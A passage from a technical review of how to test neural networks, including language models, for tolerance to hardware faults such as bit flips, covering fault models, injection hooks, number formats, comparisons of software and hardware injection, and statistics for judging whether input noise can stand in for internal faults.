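where ‖·‖² is again the sum of the squared entries. Only the product of the weight tables matters. With noise in the weights, and with variances that they choose to simplify the formula, the expected error is instead proportional to

‖W1 X‖² + ‖W2‖² + a constant,

where X is the table of all training inputs, so W1 X contains the hidden activations. This expression depends on how the network divides the work between its two layers. Multiplying W1 by 10 and dividing W2 by 10 leaves the first formula unchanged and usually changes the second.

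The small networks from the earlier examples behave linearly near x = 1, so the same reasoning applies to them. The table gives a close approximation of the output error's standard deviation when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| | Plain | Rescaled | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the input | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise in every weight | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Output lost with one hidden unit | 100% | 100% | 50% |

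Duplication doesn't improve tolerance to every kind of fault. The duplicated network does better than the plain one when a unit dies, but slightly worse under weight noise, because its hidden activations are as large as the plain network's and it has twice as many noisy weights.

Braun and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, from eight random starting points. They then changed the weights in three ways that preserve every output: rescaling units, duplicating units, and adding units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The changed networks responded to input noise exactly as the originals did. Under weight noise, all three kinds lost accuracy faster than the originals, but the duplicated networks lost it more slowly than the other two because some of the noise averaged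 out.

A fourth change had the opposite effect. Braun and colleagues altered only weights that have no influence on the training images, such as weights on a pixel that is blank in all of them. The altered networks match the originals on the training data but not on every possible input. They became more sensitive to input noise, which also changes blank pixels, but their response to weight noise did not change. An input test would therefore show a loss of robustness that did not appear in the weight-noise test.

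The theorem suggests a simple way to check for tolerance to small, independent weight errors without injecting any. A tester with access to the internals can compare the sizes of the activations and outgoing weights in two otherwise similar networks. The theorem does not cover bit flips or stuck-at faults, which don't add noise of equal variance to every weight.

### Proving safety under weight faults

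Instead of sampling faults, someone with full access to the weights could try to prove that no fault can cause an unsafe output. Verification programs already do this for input changes in some networks. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026), a September preprint, shows that the corresponding question about weights is a different class of problem.

Wurm allows each weight to vary within an interval around its intended value and asks whether every combination of permitted weights and inputs gives a safe output. If only the input can vary, a network that only computes weighted sums leads to linear equations, because its weights are fixed numbers. If two successive weights can also vary, the output contains their product. For example, weights of 1 + a and 1 + b turn an input of 1 into 1 + a + b + ab. The ab term makes the equation nonlinear even though the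 network has no nonlinear function.

For networks that compute only weighted sums, computers can efficiently answer the standard questions about input changes, but deciding whether permitted weight errors can cause an unsafe output is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. For ReLU networks, proving safety under weight errors is ∀ℝ-complete, the matching class for claims that no solution exists. Proving safety under input changes is co-NP-complete, which is already hard in the worst case, but any counterexample has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Wurm also proves that narrowing the intervals of permitted weight errors doesn't remove the difficulty, even if the intervals shrink as the network grows.

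Therefore, no efficient method can translate every weight-fault question of this kind into an input question about another network unless ∀ℝ and co-NP are equal, which nobody has ruled out.

The result concerns the hardest cases. Wurm's proof uses weights that the network reads in two places, as convolutional layers do, and it lets many weights be wrong at once. Allowing many wrong weights suits analogue chips, where every weight is slightly off. The complexity remains open when only one weight is faulty and the input can also vary. For one fixed input and one flipped bit, a tester can try every flip.

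### Whether trained networks differ in this way

One could object that these examples are too artificial to matter, since developers rarely multiply weights by 10 for no reason. If training always divided the computation between layers in a similar way, networks that resist input noise might usually resist internal faults too.

This objection has some support. Many developers train with a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which is 2 for the plain network and 100.01 for the rescaled one, so training would move away from the rescaled version. Stock and colleagues prove more generally that in their recurrent networks, at any local minimum of the penalised error, the squared weights into each hidden unit balance those out of it. In trained networks with 256 units, they found much less imbalance than chance would produce.

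Theoretical work on other networks is consistent with this. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) argues that training can favour low curvature even without an explicit penalty. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) treats networks that differ only by rescaling as one network, and claims that flatness measured this way is provably linked to smooth responses to the input.

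But balanced weights are not necessarily the most fault-tolerant. The usual penalty doesn't account for how often each unit is active, which affects how much noise it passes on. When Stock and colleagues rebalanced their trained networks to take this into account, performance without noise stayed the same, but the rebalanced networks deteriorated more slowly than the originals as more noise was added to the hidden units. No input test would have revealed that the original networks could be made more tolerant of internal noise.

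The penalty can also be the same for one unit and two. If both units of the duplicated network have incoming and outgoing weights of about 0.71, the square root of 0.5, the output is the same as before and the squared weights add up to 2, as in the plain network. The typical error under weight noise is now equal too, at 0.14. But losing one unit removes half of the duplicated network's output and all of the plain network's.

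Networks can also change between training and deployment. The scaling by Fuengfusin and Tamukoh and the rotations in *Rotated Robustness* both take place after training. Two teams could deploy the same trained model with different storage scales and get very different results under bit flips.

How much this matters depends on what the input test is for. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) studies a similar problem with robustness certificates whose values change while the network's function stays the same. It treats how often large shifts occur in ordinary training as "a separate empirical question", whose answer can't make such a certificate valid.

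Input tests also cannot guarantee a limit on the damage from a fault unless the tester knows something about the weights or activations. In the rescaling example, replacing 10 with 1,000 means that an error of 0.1 in the outgoing weight changes the output by 100. Ranking models requires less information, because a ranking can be useful even if a few pairs are in the wrong order. Finding out whether input tests rank trained models well enough requires injecting faults into models that developers have trained and stored in the usual ways.

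## Choosing and injecting the internal faults

The result of a fault test depends on the fault model, so the tester has to write one down before injecting anything. For example, someone else could repeat a test described as "flip one bit, drawn at random from all the bits of the stored 8-bit weights, before the first test image, and leave it flipped until the last." "Random weight faults at 1%" is too vague, because the 1% could refer to bits, weights or trials.

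### What to corrupt, where and for how long

Whether to corrupt weights or activations depends on the hardware failure being simulated. Wear or radiation in the memory that stores the model changes weights, while errors in the arithmetic circuits change activations. Corrupting activations also takes more work, because a tester has to do it again for each image but can corrupt a weight once and then run a thousand images through the network.

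A stored model also contains numbers besides its weights that can go wrong. *Rotated Robustness* tests faults only in the 8-bit weights of the layers that compute weighted sums, and leaves out the scale factors that convert those weights back into real numbers. One wrong scale factor alters a whole group of weights, so a test restricted to weights can miss faults that do more damage per bit.

If every memory cell is equally likely to fail, every stored bit should have the same chance of being selected for a fault. Testers can break this rule by accident when they pick a layer at random and then a weight within it. If one layer has 1,000 weights and another has 1,000,000, this procedure selects each weight in the small layer a thousand times as often as each weight in the large one.

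Such a bias matters because some parts of a network are more sensitive than others. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into six small language models running on a graphics processor (GPU). In one model, Qwen3-0.6B, more than 18% of the errors that appeared in the output layer changed the model's answer. For normalisation layers, the share was generally below 2%.

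Timing matters most for momentary faults in language models. These models produce an answer one token at a time, so the earlier an error occurs, the more of the answer it can affect. Most language models keep intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache and reuse them for each new token. If a wrong activation enters this cache, a fault that lasted one step keeps affecting the rest of the answer.

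The specification also needs to include how long the fault lasts. A transient fault corrupts one calculation, a flipped bit in memory lasts until that memory is overwritten, and a stuck-at fault remains even after overwriting.

### Applying the fault and removing it

Most machine-learning libraries let a tester attach a function, called a hook, to a layer. The hook runs each time the layer has computed its output, and whatever it returns replaces that output. PyTorchFI, a common fault injector, works this way, and LLMFI injects faults into language models. In pseudocode, a hook that flips one bit of one activation looks like this:

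```
count = 0

function corrupt(output):
    if step == target_step:
        output = copy(output)
        output[position] = flip_bit(output[position], bit)
        count = count + 1
    return output

hook = attach(layer, corrupt)
run(model, test_input)
remove(hook)
check that count == 1
```

A hook can also run before the layer does and change a weight just in time for one calculation. For a lasting weight fault, it is simpler to overwrite the stored number and put it back afterwards:

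```
saved = layer.weight[position]
layer.weight[position] = flip_bit(saved, bit)
check that exactly one stored bit differs from saved
run(model, all_test_inputs)
layer.weight[position] = saved
check that no stored bit differs from saved
```

These checks should compare bits, not values. Comparing values could report a difference between two identical bit patterns, because some patterns stand for "not a number" (NaN), which does not equal even itself. It could also miss a real flip, because zero and minus zero count as equal although their sign bits differ. The program must restore the weight even if the run crashes, or the next trial will start with two faults.

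*GoldenTransformer* (Howard, 2025) presents an open-source tool that handles much of this for transformers. The tool copies the original parameters where necessary and can restore them after a fault. It can flip bits, add noise, set activations to zero or switch off parts of an attention layer, and each fault type has a severity setting. For bit flips, severity is the probability of a flip, but for activation faults it may be the size of the noise or the share of activations affected. Two faults of different types can therefore both have a severity of 0.1 without being equally strong.

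A tester can change a stored number that the network doesn't use. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Diffusers, a Hugging Face software library, in which a function merges three weight tables of an attention layer into one to save time. The original tables stay in memory, but the layer no longer reads them. According to the paper, when developers fine-tune the old tables, training appears to succeed but the model's behaviour doesn't change. A fault in those tables would also have no effect, so a tester who didn't know they were unused would record perfect fault tolerance. To rule this out, the tester can set a whole table to zero before the experiment and see whether the output changes.

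Chai and colleagues also count the faults that occurred in each run and compare the count with the number planned. A trial has to be left out of the results if its planned fault never happened, but it has to stay in if the fault happened and the answer was still right, because the test is meant to measure how often that occurs.

The last two checks are runs without a fault. In the first, the hook is attached but returns the output unchanged, which shows whether the hook itself disturbs the network. The second uses the restored network after the trials, and its output should match a fault-free output saved at the start. Both checks require the network to give the same output every time for the same input, so a language model should always pick its most likely next token instead of drawing one at random.

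### What one flipped bit does to a number

The effect of a bit flip depends on the number format. The 16-bit floating-point format FP16 has one sign bit s, five exponent bits e and ten fraction bits m, which together stand for

(−1)^s × 2^(e−15) × 1.m

A weight of 0.02 is about 1.28 × 2⁻⁶, so e is 9, or 01001 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 16 to e and multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, which gives about 1,311. Flipping the last fraction bit changes the weight by only 0.000015. Many language models use another 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits. In that format, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.02 into about 7 × 10³⁶.

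An 8-bit integer (INT8) can hold values from −128 to 127. Its top bit counts for −128, so flipping this bit turns 5 into −123. The network multiplies the integer by a scale factor to get the weight. With a factor of 0.004, the integer 5 stands for a weight of 0.02, and the flip changes that weight to about −0.49.

| Format | Flipped bit | A weight of 0.02 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | Top exponent bit | 1,311 |
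| FP16 | Second exponent bit | 0.00008 |
| FP16 | Sign bit | −0.02 |
| FP16 | Last fraction bit | 0.01999 |
| bfloat16 | Top exponent bit | 7 × 10³⁶ |
| INT8, scale 0.004 | Top bit | −0.49 |
| INT8, scale 0.004 | Last bit | 0.016 |

A tester of INT8 models has to flip bits in the stored integers. Some software converts the weights to floating point before computing, and a hook that flips a bit in the converted copy would produce errors that a flip in the stored integer can't.

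Random noise is a poor substitute for such flips. Of the 16 possible flips in the FP16 weight, 15 change it by 0.3 or less and one changes it by 1,311. The median change is about 0.003, but the root mean square is about 328. Gaussian noise can't match both figures. With a standard deviation of 0.003, it would practically never produce the large error, and with one of 328, it would corrupt almost every weight.

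A test that includes only some of the bits can be just as misleading. GoldenTransformer flips only fraction bits, so each flip changes a weight by at most half its value. When Howard injected such flips into ten layers of GPT-2, one layer at a time with 30 random repetitions per layer, perplexity rose significantly for only one layer. This experiment didn't test exponent flips. Howard also added Gaussian noise to the weights of a model that classifies film reviews, and accuracy fell in every layer he tested. He calls this noise synthetic and acknowledges that it doesn't cover the range of real bit-level faults.

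Chai and colleagues flipped bits at selected positions in 32-bit registers, the small memory cells that hold the numbers a GPU is working on. They counted silent data corruptions, meaning runs that finished without an error message but produced at least one wrong token. Flips in the low-order bits caused silent corruption in less than 1% of runs. Flips in the top exponent bit caused it in up to 23% of runs for GPT-2 and 24% for Llama 3.2. In one traced example, a single flip changed 0.2 to about 7 × 10³⁷. Flips in the sign bit, which is next to the top exponent bit, did far less harm.

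### Random flips and chosen flips

Bits can be flipped at random to simulate accidents or chosen to simulate attacks, and the results can differ enormously. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) showed this for image and speech classifiers with 8-bit weights. Flipping 100 random bits in ResNet-20, a small image classifier, lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the bits were chosen, only 2 to 24 flips were needed to reduce networks of 12 designs to random guessing.

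Yao and colleagues found these bits by using the gradient to estimate how much each flip would raise the network's error. They built up a short list step by step and kept only bits that they could flip on a real machine. The attack used Rowhammer, a technique that reads some rows of a memory chip so rapidly that cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge. The attacker had to know the model's weights. Flipping further bits outside the list reduced the damage, so the harm from several faults isn't the sum of their separate effects.

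Random flips in 8-bit weights, like those caused by radiation, can cause catastrophic failure. *Rotated Robustness* reports 500 random trials on OPT-125M, 26 of which ended that way. Each trial flipped each weight bit with a probability of 3 in 10,000. The layers concerned hold about 85 million weights, or 680 million bits, so a trial flipped about 200,000 of them. In the worst trial, perplexity reached 6,442.

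To find the cause, *Rotated Robustness* narrows down the flips in some of the failed trials and replays the candidates one at a time. In these trials, a single flipped bit was enough to reproduce the collapse. The faulty weights all multiplied the same activation, channel 706, which reaches about 6 while its neighbours mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. Because the activation multiplies the weight's error, the same flip does at least 30 times as much immediate damage here as on an ordinary channel.

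If every collapse came from one critical bit, the 5.2% failure rate implies about 180 such bits among the 680 million. A tester who flipped one random bit per trial would need almost four million trials, on average, to hit one. This estimate is rough because the paper traces only some of the failures, but it shows why a few thousand harmless single flips don't rule out a catastrophic one.

Rare failures also make averages hard to interpret. Suppose one classifier scores 92% in 95 of 100 trials and 12% in the other five, while another scores 88% in every trial. Both average 88%, but only the first ever fails badly. Perplexity has no upper limit, so a single trial can noticeably raise the average. The worst OPT-125M trial adds about 13 to the mean perplexity of all 500 trials but leaves the median unchanged. A fault test should therefore report the median, the worst result and the share of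 trials beyond a failure threshold fixed in advance.

### Does software injection represent hardware faults?

Hooks can only change numbers that the software exposes, such as weights and activations. Faults can also corrupt a GPU's memory addresses, loop counters and partial sums. To include these faults, some researchers inject at the instruction level, changing register contents while the GPU executes individual instructions.

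Chai and colleagues injected faults with an extended version of the tool NVBitFI. Averaged over the six models, 21.7% of runs with one fault ended in a crash or a wrong output, compared with 85.6% of runs with eight faults. Crashes became the most common outcome as the number of faults increased. More than 90% of the crashes came from invalid addresses, registers or instruction operands, none of which a hook on a layer would alter. Of 200 silent corruptions they examined, 89% were numerical errors, the kind that software injection is meant to imitate. In the other 11%, a wrong address made the program read or write the wrong memory location.

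Chai and colleagues argue from such cases that injection into weights and activations is inadequate, but they didn't run the two methods side by side. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) did so on three image classifiers in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*. In software, they used PyTorchFI to flip bits in weights and activations. At the instruction level, they held single bits at 0 or 1 in the registers and arithmetic units used by one thread (one of the many sequences of instructions that a GPU runs in parallel).

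At most 10% of the single weight flips changed a prediction, compared with up to 31% of the instruction-level faults. This comparison is unequal, because one stuck register bit can corrupt many calculations, while a flipped weight bit changes only one stored number. Up to 47.5% of register faults crashed or hung the program, which never happened with software injection.

Esposito and colleagues therefore measured how often each stuck bit produced a wrong value and injected software flips at similar rates. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy at the higher of two error rates, up to about one bit in 100,000.

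| | MobileNetV2 | ResNet18 | LeNet5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 81.3% | 88.1% | 98.0% |
| Weight flips (software) | 66.6% | 30.7% | 75.5% |
| Activation flips (software) | 67.4% | 74.0% | 75.1% |
| Stuck bits in arithmetic units | 34.3% | 67.3% | 86.2% |

Software injection understated the damage for MobileNetV2 and overstated it for LeNet5. For ResNet18, weight flips greatly overstated the damage, while activation flips came fairly close. No single correction factor would fix the results for all three networks. A likely reason for the mismatch is that a stuck bit repeatedly corrupts the same digit, whereas the software flips bits at random positions.

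The choice of method can also change which protection looks best. Ranger, which limits activations to an expected range, raised ResNet18's accuracy under weight flips from 30.7% to 43.9%, but lowered it under faults in the arithmetic units from 67.3% to 42.5%. An engineer who relied on the software test would have added a protection that reduced accuracy under those hardware faults.

*On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems* (Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues, 2025) compared software injection with faults in a different kind of chip, an FPGA, whose circuits depend on a configuration memory. A flipped bit in that memory can rewire the circuit until someone reloads the configuration. The researchers ran 14 image classifiers on an FPGA and injected 5,000 configuration faults for each. In separate software tests, they flipped weight bits or held activation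 bits at 1. After every injection, the network classified 500 images.

| Effect of one fault | Configuration bit (hardware) | Weight bit (software) | Activation bit (software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.07% | 0.13% | 22.76% |
| Only confidence scores change | 0.28% | 50.14% | 58.02% |
| Up to 10% of answers change | 5.92% | 24.51% | 12.68% |
| More than 10% of answers change | 6.61% | 25.22% | 6.54% |
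| Crash or hang | 1.12% | 0% | 0% |

Buccellato and colleagues conclude that software injection tends to underestimate the impact of faults. That holds only among faults with a visible effect. Of these, 47% of the configuration flips on the chip changed more than 10% of the answers, compared with 25% of the weight flips and 8% of the activation faults injected in software. Among all injected faults, weight flips did so almost four times as often as configuration flips. To estimate failure rates in service from these figures, an engineer would also need to know how many bits of each kind there are and how often they flip.

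The chip also ran the networks in INT8, while the software tests used 32-bit floating point. Rounding to 8-bit integers can remove small errors, which may explain part of the difference in confidence changes. An 8-bit integer also can't jump to an enormous value, as a floating-point weight can. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the injection method with that of the number format.

The configuration faults affected all 14 networks in much the same way, while the networks' responses to software faults varied widely. This is the more important result for ranking models, because a network that ranks first under software weight flips may have no advantage on this chip. Buccellato and colleagues leave open whether software injection is a good approximation for faults in stored data alone.

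Physical experiments on memory chips suggest that even stored data doesn't fail the way most software tests assume. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, held a probe 1 mm above a 4 MB memory chip and fired a single electromagnetic pulse. At the most sensitive spot, the pulse corrupted about 15% of the bytes. The damage followed a regular pattern along the memory addresses and recurred in the same places over several days of testing. Software tests usually flip bits independently at random, which reproduces neither the pattern nor the recurrence.

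Breier and colleagues tested 352 damaged versions of four image classifiers. Each version had faults in one piece of its weights, up to 4 MB in size. Nearly all of the floating-point versions fell to about random-guessing accuracy, which is 0.1% for 1,000 classes. Some INT8 versions did much better. VGG-11, a large classifier, was 68.2% accurate without faults and 68.1% with faults in a middle piece, but only 0.15% with faults in the first piece.

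Some of the integer models' advantage may be specific to this pulse. It often set whole bytes to 255 or 254, which represent the small weights −1 and −2 in the usual signed format. Four bytes of 255 in a row make a 32-bit floating-point weight NaN, and four bytes of 254 make it about −1.7 × 10³⁸. A pulse that set bytes to 128, which represents −128, might do more harm to INT8 models.

The experiment didn't include ordinary software flips for comparison. Only the memory chip received the pulse, and the damaged models ran on an ordinary PC. This set-up suggests a compromise in which a tester records the damage pattern of a real chip once and applies it in software to as many models as necessary. This would reproduce faults in stored weights more faithfully than random flips do. It would still miss crashes and arithmetic errors, because the processor running the damaged model works correctly.

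## Testing whether one perturbation can replace another

Researchers need to run both an input test and fault injection and compare the results before using the input test as a replacement. Software engineers have made a similar comparison in ordinary programs to find out whether corrupting the data a component exchanges with the rest of the program has the same effect as a bug in the component's code.

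### Corrupted data in place of faulty code

Many programs use components that other people wrote, such as a library that reads XML files. To find out how a bug in the library would affect the program, a tester can either alter the library's code or corrupt the data at its interface, meaning the function calls and shared data through which the program uses the library. Altering the code works best with the original source, which the tester may not have, and many alterations have no visible effect. Corrupting interface data avoids both problems.

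In *Injection Of Faults At Component Interfaces And Inside The Component Code*, Moraes, Barbosa and colleagues (2006) compared two ways of injecting faults into Java and C applications. They corrupted the parameters of function calls at component interfaces, and they changed the code inside components to imitate typical programming errors drawn from an earlier study of real bugs. The two methods affected the applications differently, so corrupted parameters were not a good substitute for the code faults.

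In *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014) ran three libraries (SQLite, Libxml2 and Libbzip2) once without a fault and once with each of 2,957 small code changes. They recorded what the library wrote to memory the main program could read. About 62% of the changes had no effect outside the library. Of the changes that corrupted that memory, fewer than 40% corrupted 8 bytes or less, and the median was between 50 and 110 bytes, depending on the library.

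Injection tools of the time typically flipped single bits or bytes, or returned a wrong value while leaving memory intact. In these experiments, 75% of the wrong return values came with corrupted memory. Only 22.5% of SQLite's failures involved a wrong return value.

In *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces* (online in 2018, in print in 2020), Natella, Winter and colleagues extended this work to ten C and C++ programs and 10,287 code faults. The table lists their observations beside their recommendations.

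| | Effect of the code faults | Recommended injection |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of corrupted data | From a few bytes to several megabytes | Both small and large areas, in proportion to the size of the interface data |
| Error signals | Silent corruption in 45.8% of cases, a signal alone in 38.2%, both in 16.0% | All three, with the emphasis on silent corruption |
| Wrong values | Mostly numbers close to the correct one, or special values such as 0; few bit flips | A mix of small offsets, special values and bit flips, plus random values for binary or floating-point data |
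| Lists and other structures | Missing or wrong elements, seldom a mixture | Cut the structure short or replace some of its elements |
| Timing | One or a few function calls, but up to hundreds in some loops | One or a few calls, with repeated injection in loops |

Natella and colleagues didn't inject these richer errors. They leave open whether an injector could reproduce the pattern of errors they observed, let alone the failures that followed.

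Their finding that bit flips are rare applies to programming errors, not to hardware faults in a network, which are often bit flips. Their method is more useful here, because a tester can likewise record a network's activations just after a fault and check whether the proposed substitute produces similar ones.

An input test starts at a disadvantage in such a check because input noise doesn't let the tester choose exactly what a network's later layers receive. With an output perturbation, which corrupts data after a component has returned it, the tester can choose exactly what the rest of the program receives.

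### Setting up the comparison for networks

The tester tests the input perturbation and the internal fault on the same models and inputs. An input counts as a failure if the undisturbed model classifies it correctly and the disturbed model doesn't. The count has to exclude inputs that the undisturbed model gets wrong, because they would usually be wrong in both tests and make the tests look more alike than they are.

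Both disturbances need to be tested at several strengths, because their effects can grow at different rates. Suppose input noise with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 lowers a model's accuracy by 4, 10 and 17 percentage points. Suppose also that flipping one weight bit in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 lowers it by 1, 10 and 60 points. A tester who used only the middle strength of each would conclude that the two have the same effect.

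A noise level and a flip rate have no common unit, so the tester needs another scale on which to compare them. One option is the relative change in the activations at a chosen layer:

r = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

h is the list of undisturbed activations, h′ is the list of disturbed activations, and ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the parts classifier from the first section, the sound part measuring (3, 2) has activations of 4 and 1, so ‖h‖ is about 4.12. The table gives r for three of the disturbances from that section.

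| Disturbance | h1, h2 | r | Loss of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread measurement | 3, 3 | 0.54 | 5 |
| Activation h1 drops to 0 | 0, 1 | 0.97 | 4 |
| Damaged weight | 4, 4 | 0.73 | 6 |

The activation fault causes the largest change but the smallest loss of margin, because the classifier's output layer gives h2 twice the weight of h1. If two disturbances have the same r but cause different numbers of failures, the difference must come from which activations they change and in which direction. This matters because a tester can correct the strength of an input test but usually not its direction.

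The chosen layer has to come after the fault, because earlier layers don't change. It also shouldn't be too near the output, where matching r would be almost the same as matching the damage itself. A few extreme bit flips can dominate the average of r, so the tester should also compare the median and the highest few percent. Runs with infinite or undefined activations should be counted separately.

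Repeated runs without a disturbance show how much the answers vary on their own. Natella and colleagues forced random number generators to return the same sequence in every run and found no deviation between fault-free runs. A network's answers can vary even without random choices, because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. If two clean runs disagree on 2% of the inputs, a disturbance that changes 3% of the answers has shown very little effect.

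Finally, the tester should set aside some models and some faults until the end. The tester can tune the type of noise, its strength and the layer for r to fit the models at hand, so a fair test fixes these choices on one group of models and applies them unchanged to another. A fine-tuned copy of a model from the first group hardly counts as new, because most of its weights are nearly the same. To set aside faults, the tester could, for example, choose the noise using flips in the early layers and then test it against flips in the late ones.

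### When matching makes agreement meaningless

The other common scale is accuracy itself. The tester adjusts the noise until it lowers the model's accuracy by as much as the fault does, say 10 points. The equal losses are then no evidence that noise can replace the fault, because the tester made them equal. Almost any disturbance could be adjusted to match the fault in this way, including blurring the images or running a program that leaves the network unchanged and replaces correct answers with wrong ones at random.

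Matching two perturbations on accuracy is still a sensible first step before other comparisons. Once both cause the same accuracy loss, the tester can check whether the same images fail, whether the losses stay equal at other strengths, and whether the worst trials are equally bad.

The comparison is more informative if the tester uses one noise level for all models than if they adjust it for each model. Separate adjustment makes the noise and the flips cause equal losses in each model, so both necessarily rank the models in the same order. With one noise level, the rankings can differ, and so can the losses on new models. Suppose that, across five models, noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 and a certain flip rate both cause an average loss of 10 points. On three new models, the same noise causes losses of 9, 11 and 14 points, while the same flip rate causes losses of 10, 12 and 31.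 The losses differ by only 1 point for the first two models but by 17 for the third.

### Showing that two failure rates are close enough

A small experiment can easily miss a large difference between two failure rates, so the lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that the rates are equal. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the rates differ by at least the equivalence margin, and checks whether the data contradict it.

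The usual method is two one-sided tests. With a margin of 3 points, the first asks whether the data rule out that the fault test's failure rate is 3 points or more above the input test's. The second asks whether they rule out that it is 3 points or more below. If both reject at the 5% level, the tester can claim equivalence. The same result follows if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and 3 points. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests has its own 5% risk of error. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂ from n independent runs each, the interval is approximately

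(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.645 × √( (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n )

Suppose the input test causes failures in 12.0% of runs and the fault test in 13.5%.

| Runs per test | 90% interval for the difference | p-value for a difference | Larger of the two one-sided p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −0.2 to 3.2 points | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 8,000 | 0.6 to 2.4 points | 0.004 | 0.002 |

With 2,000 runs, the interval includes both zero and 3 points, so the experiment was too small to show either a difference or equivalence. With 8,000 runs, the rates differ significantly but are equivalent within the margin. These results are compatible because faults cause slightly more failures than noise, but the gap is smaller than the tester had agreed to accept.

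A tester can work out the required number of runs in advance. If both true rates were 12%, about 2,000 runs per test would give an 80% chance of showing equivalence. If the true rates were 12.0% and 13.5%, the tester would need about 6,100 runs per test for the same chance.

The result depends on the margin, so the tester has to choose it before seeing the data and base it on the decision the test will inform. If a specification allows failures in 15% of runs and the input test gives 12%, a margin of 3 percentage points makes sense. A fixed number of points is a poor choice when failures are rare, because rates of 0.5% and 3% differ by less than 3 points even though one is six times the other.

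If a safety engineer cares only that faults aren't much worse than noise, the first of the two one-sided tests is enough. In the example, that test is also the harder one to pass, and it fails with 2,000 runs.

To claim that the rates are equivalent at every strength, a tester can test each strength at the 5% level, because the claim requires every test to pass. But if the tester tries ten strengths and reports only the one that passed, the risk of a false claim is well above 5%.

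### Whether the same inputs fail

Equal failure rates can hide different failures. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 images through both tests, and each test makes 120 of them fail.

| | Fails under the fault | Survives the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fails under noise | 60 | 60 |
| Survives the noise | 60 | 820 |

The two tests agree on 880 of the 1,000 images, which sounds impressive. But most images survive both, and two unrelated tests with these failure rates would agree on about 789 by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the tests achieve:

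κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.12² + 0.88² = 0.7888, so κ is (0.88 − 0.7888) / 0.2112, or about 0.43. A value of 1 would mean that the same 120 images fail in both tests, and 0 would mean that about 14 images fail in both, the overlap expected by chance.

Whether a kappa of 0.43 is good enough depends on the use. If a company sends a human reviewer the 120 images that fail under noise, it catches half the images that the fault would break. Sending 120 random images would catch only about 14, so the noise test helps, but a safety engineer would still have to explain the 60 missed images. Kappa also changes with the failure rate, so the four counts should always appear beside it.

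Kappa also needs a benchmark, because two random faults from the same fault model don't make the network fail on exactly the same images. If two such faults typically share 66 of their 120 failures, their kappa is about 0.49, and noise, with a kappa of 0.43, predicts which images a fault will affect almost as well as another fault does. If they share 110, their kappa is about 0.91, and noise is a poor substitute for a fault.

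Using the same images in both tests also narrows the confidence interval here. The formula assumes separate samples and, with 1,000 runs per test and 12% failures in each, gives a 90% interval of ±2.4 points. With shared images, only those that fail in exactly one test affect the difference. There are 120 such images, which gives an interval of ±1.8 points.

### Whether the models come in the same order

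Someone who wants to choose between models needs the two tests to rank them similarly. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares the two orders. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. In this example, six models lose accuracy under noise and under faults:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
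|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost under noise | 5 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| Points lost under faults | 20 | 31 | 26 | 45 | 38 | 60 |
| Rank under noise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rank under faults | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Four of the six models differ by one rank between the two orders, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is about 0.89. Of the 15 possible pairs of models, 13 are in the same order. If the orders were unrelated, a correlation at least this high would occur in 12 of the 720 possible arrangements, or 1.7%. With only six models, the true correlation is still very uncertain, and a common approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.99.

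Lanzaro and colleagues used the same measure to test whether the parts of memory that a library uses most when it works correctly are also the parts that its bugs corrupt most often. The correlation was 0.95 for Libxml2, 0.88 for SQLite and 0.57 for Libbzip2. All three p-values were practically zero because each library provided many memory addresses to compare. Such small p-values show that some relationship exists, but not that it is strong enough to rely on. Because the correlations varied so much between libraries, a correlation found in one system may not hold in another.

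The choice of models can inflate a correlation. If three of the six are large classifiers that resist both noise and faults and three are small ones that resist neither, ρ will be high even if results under noise don't distinguish between the large ones. A buyer choosing among the large ones needs the correlation within that group. Reporting how much worse a wrong choice would be is also useful. If the buyer picks B over C because B does better under noise, the loss under faults is 31 points instead of 26, which may not matter much.

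### How many faults to inject

Testers often choose the number of faults with a formula that Leveugle and colleagues presented in *Statistical Fault Injection* (2009). Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (2023), examined how it applies to image classifiers:

n = N / (1 + e² (N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

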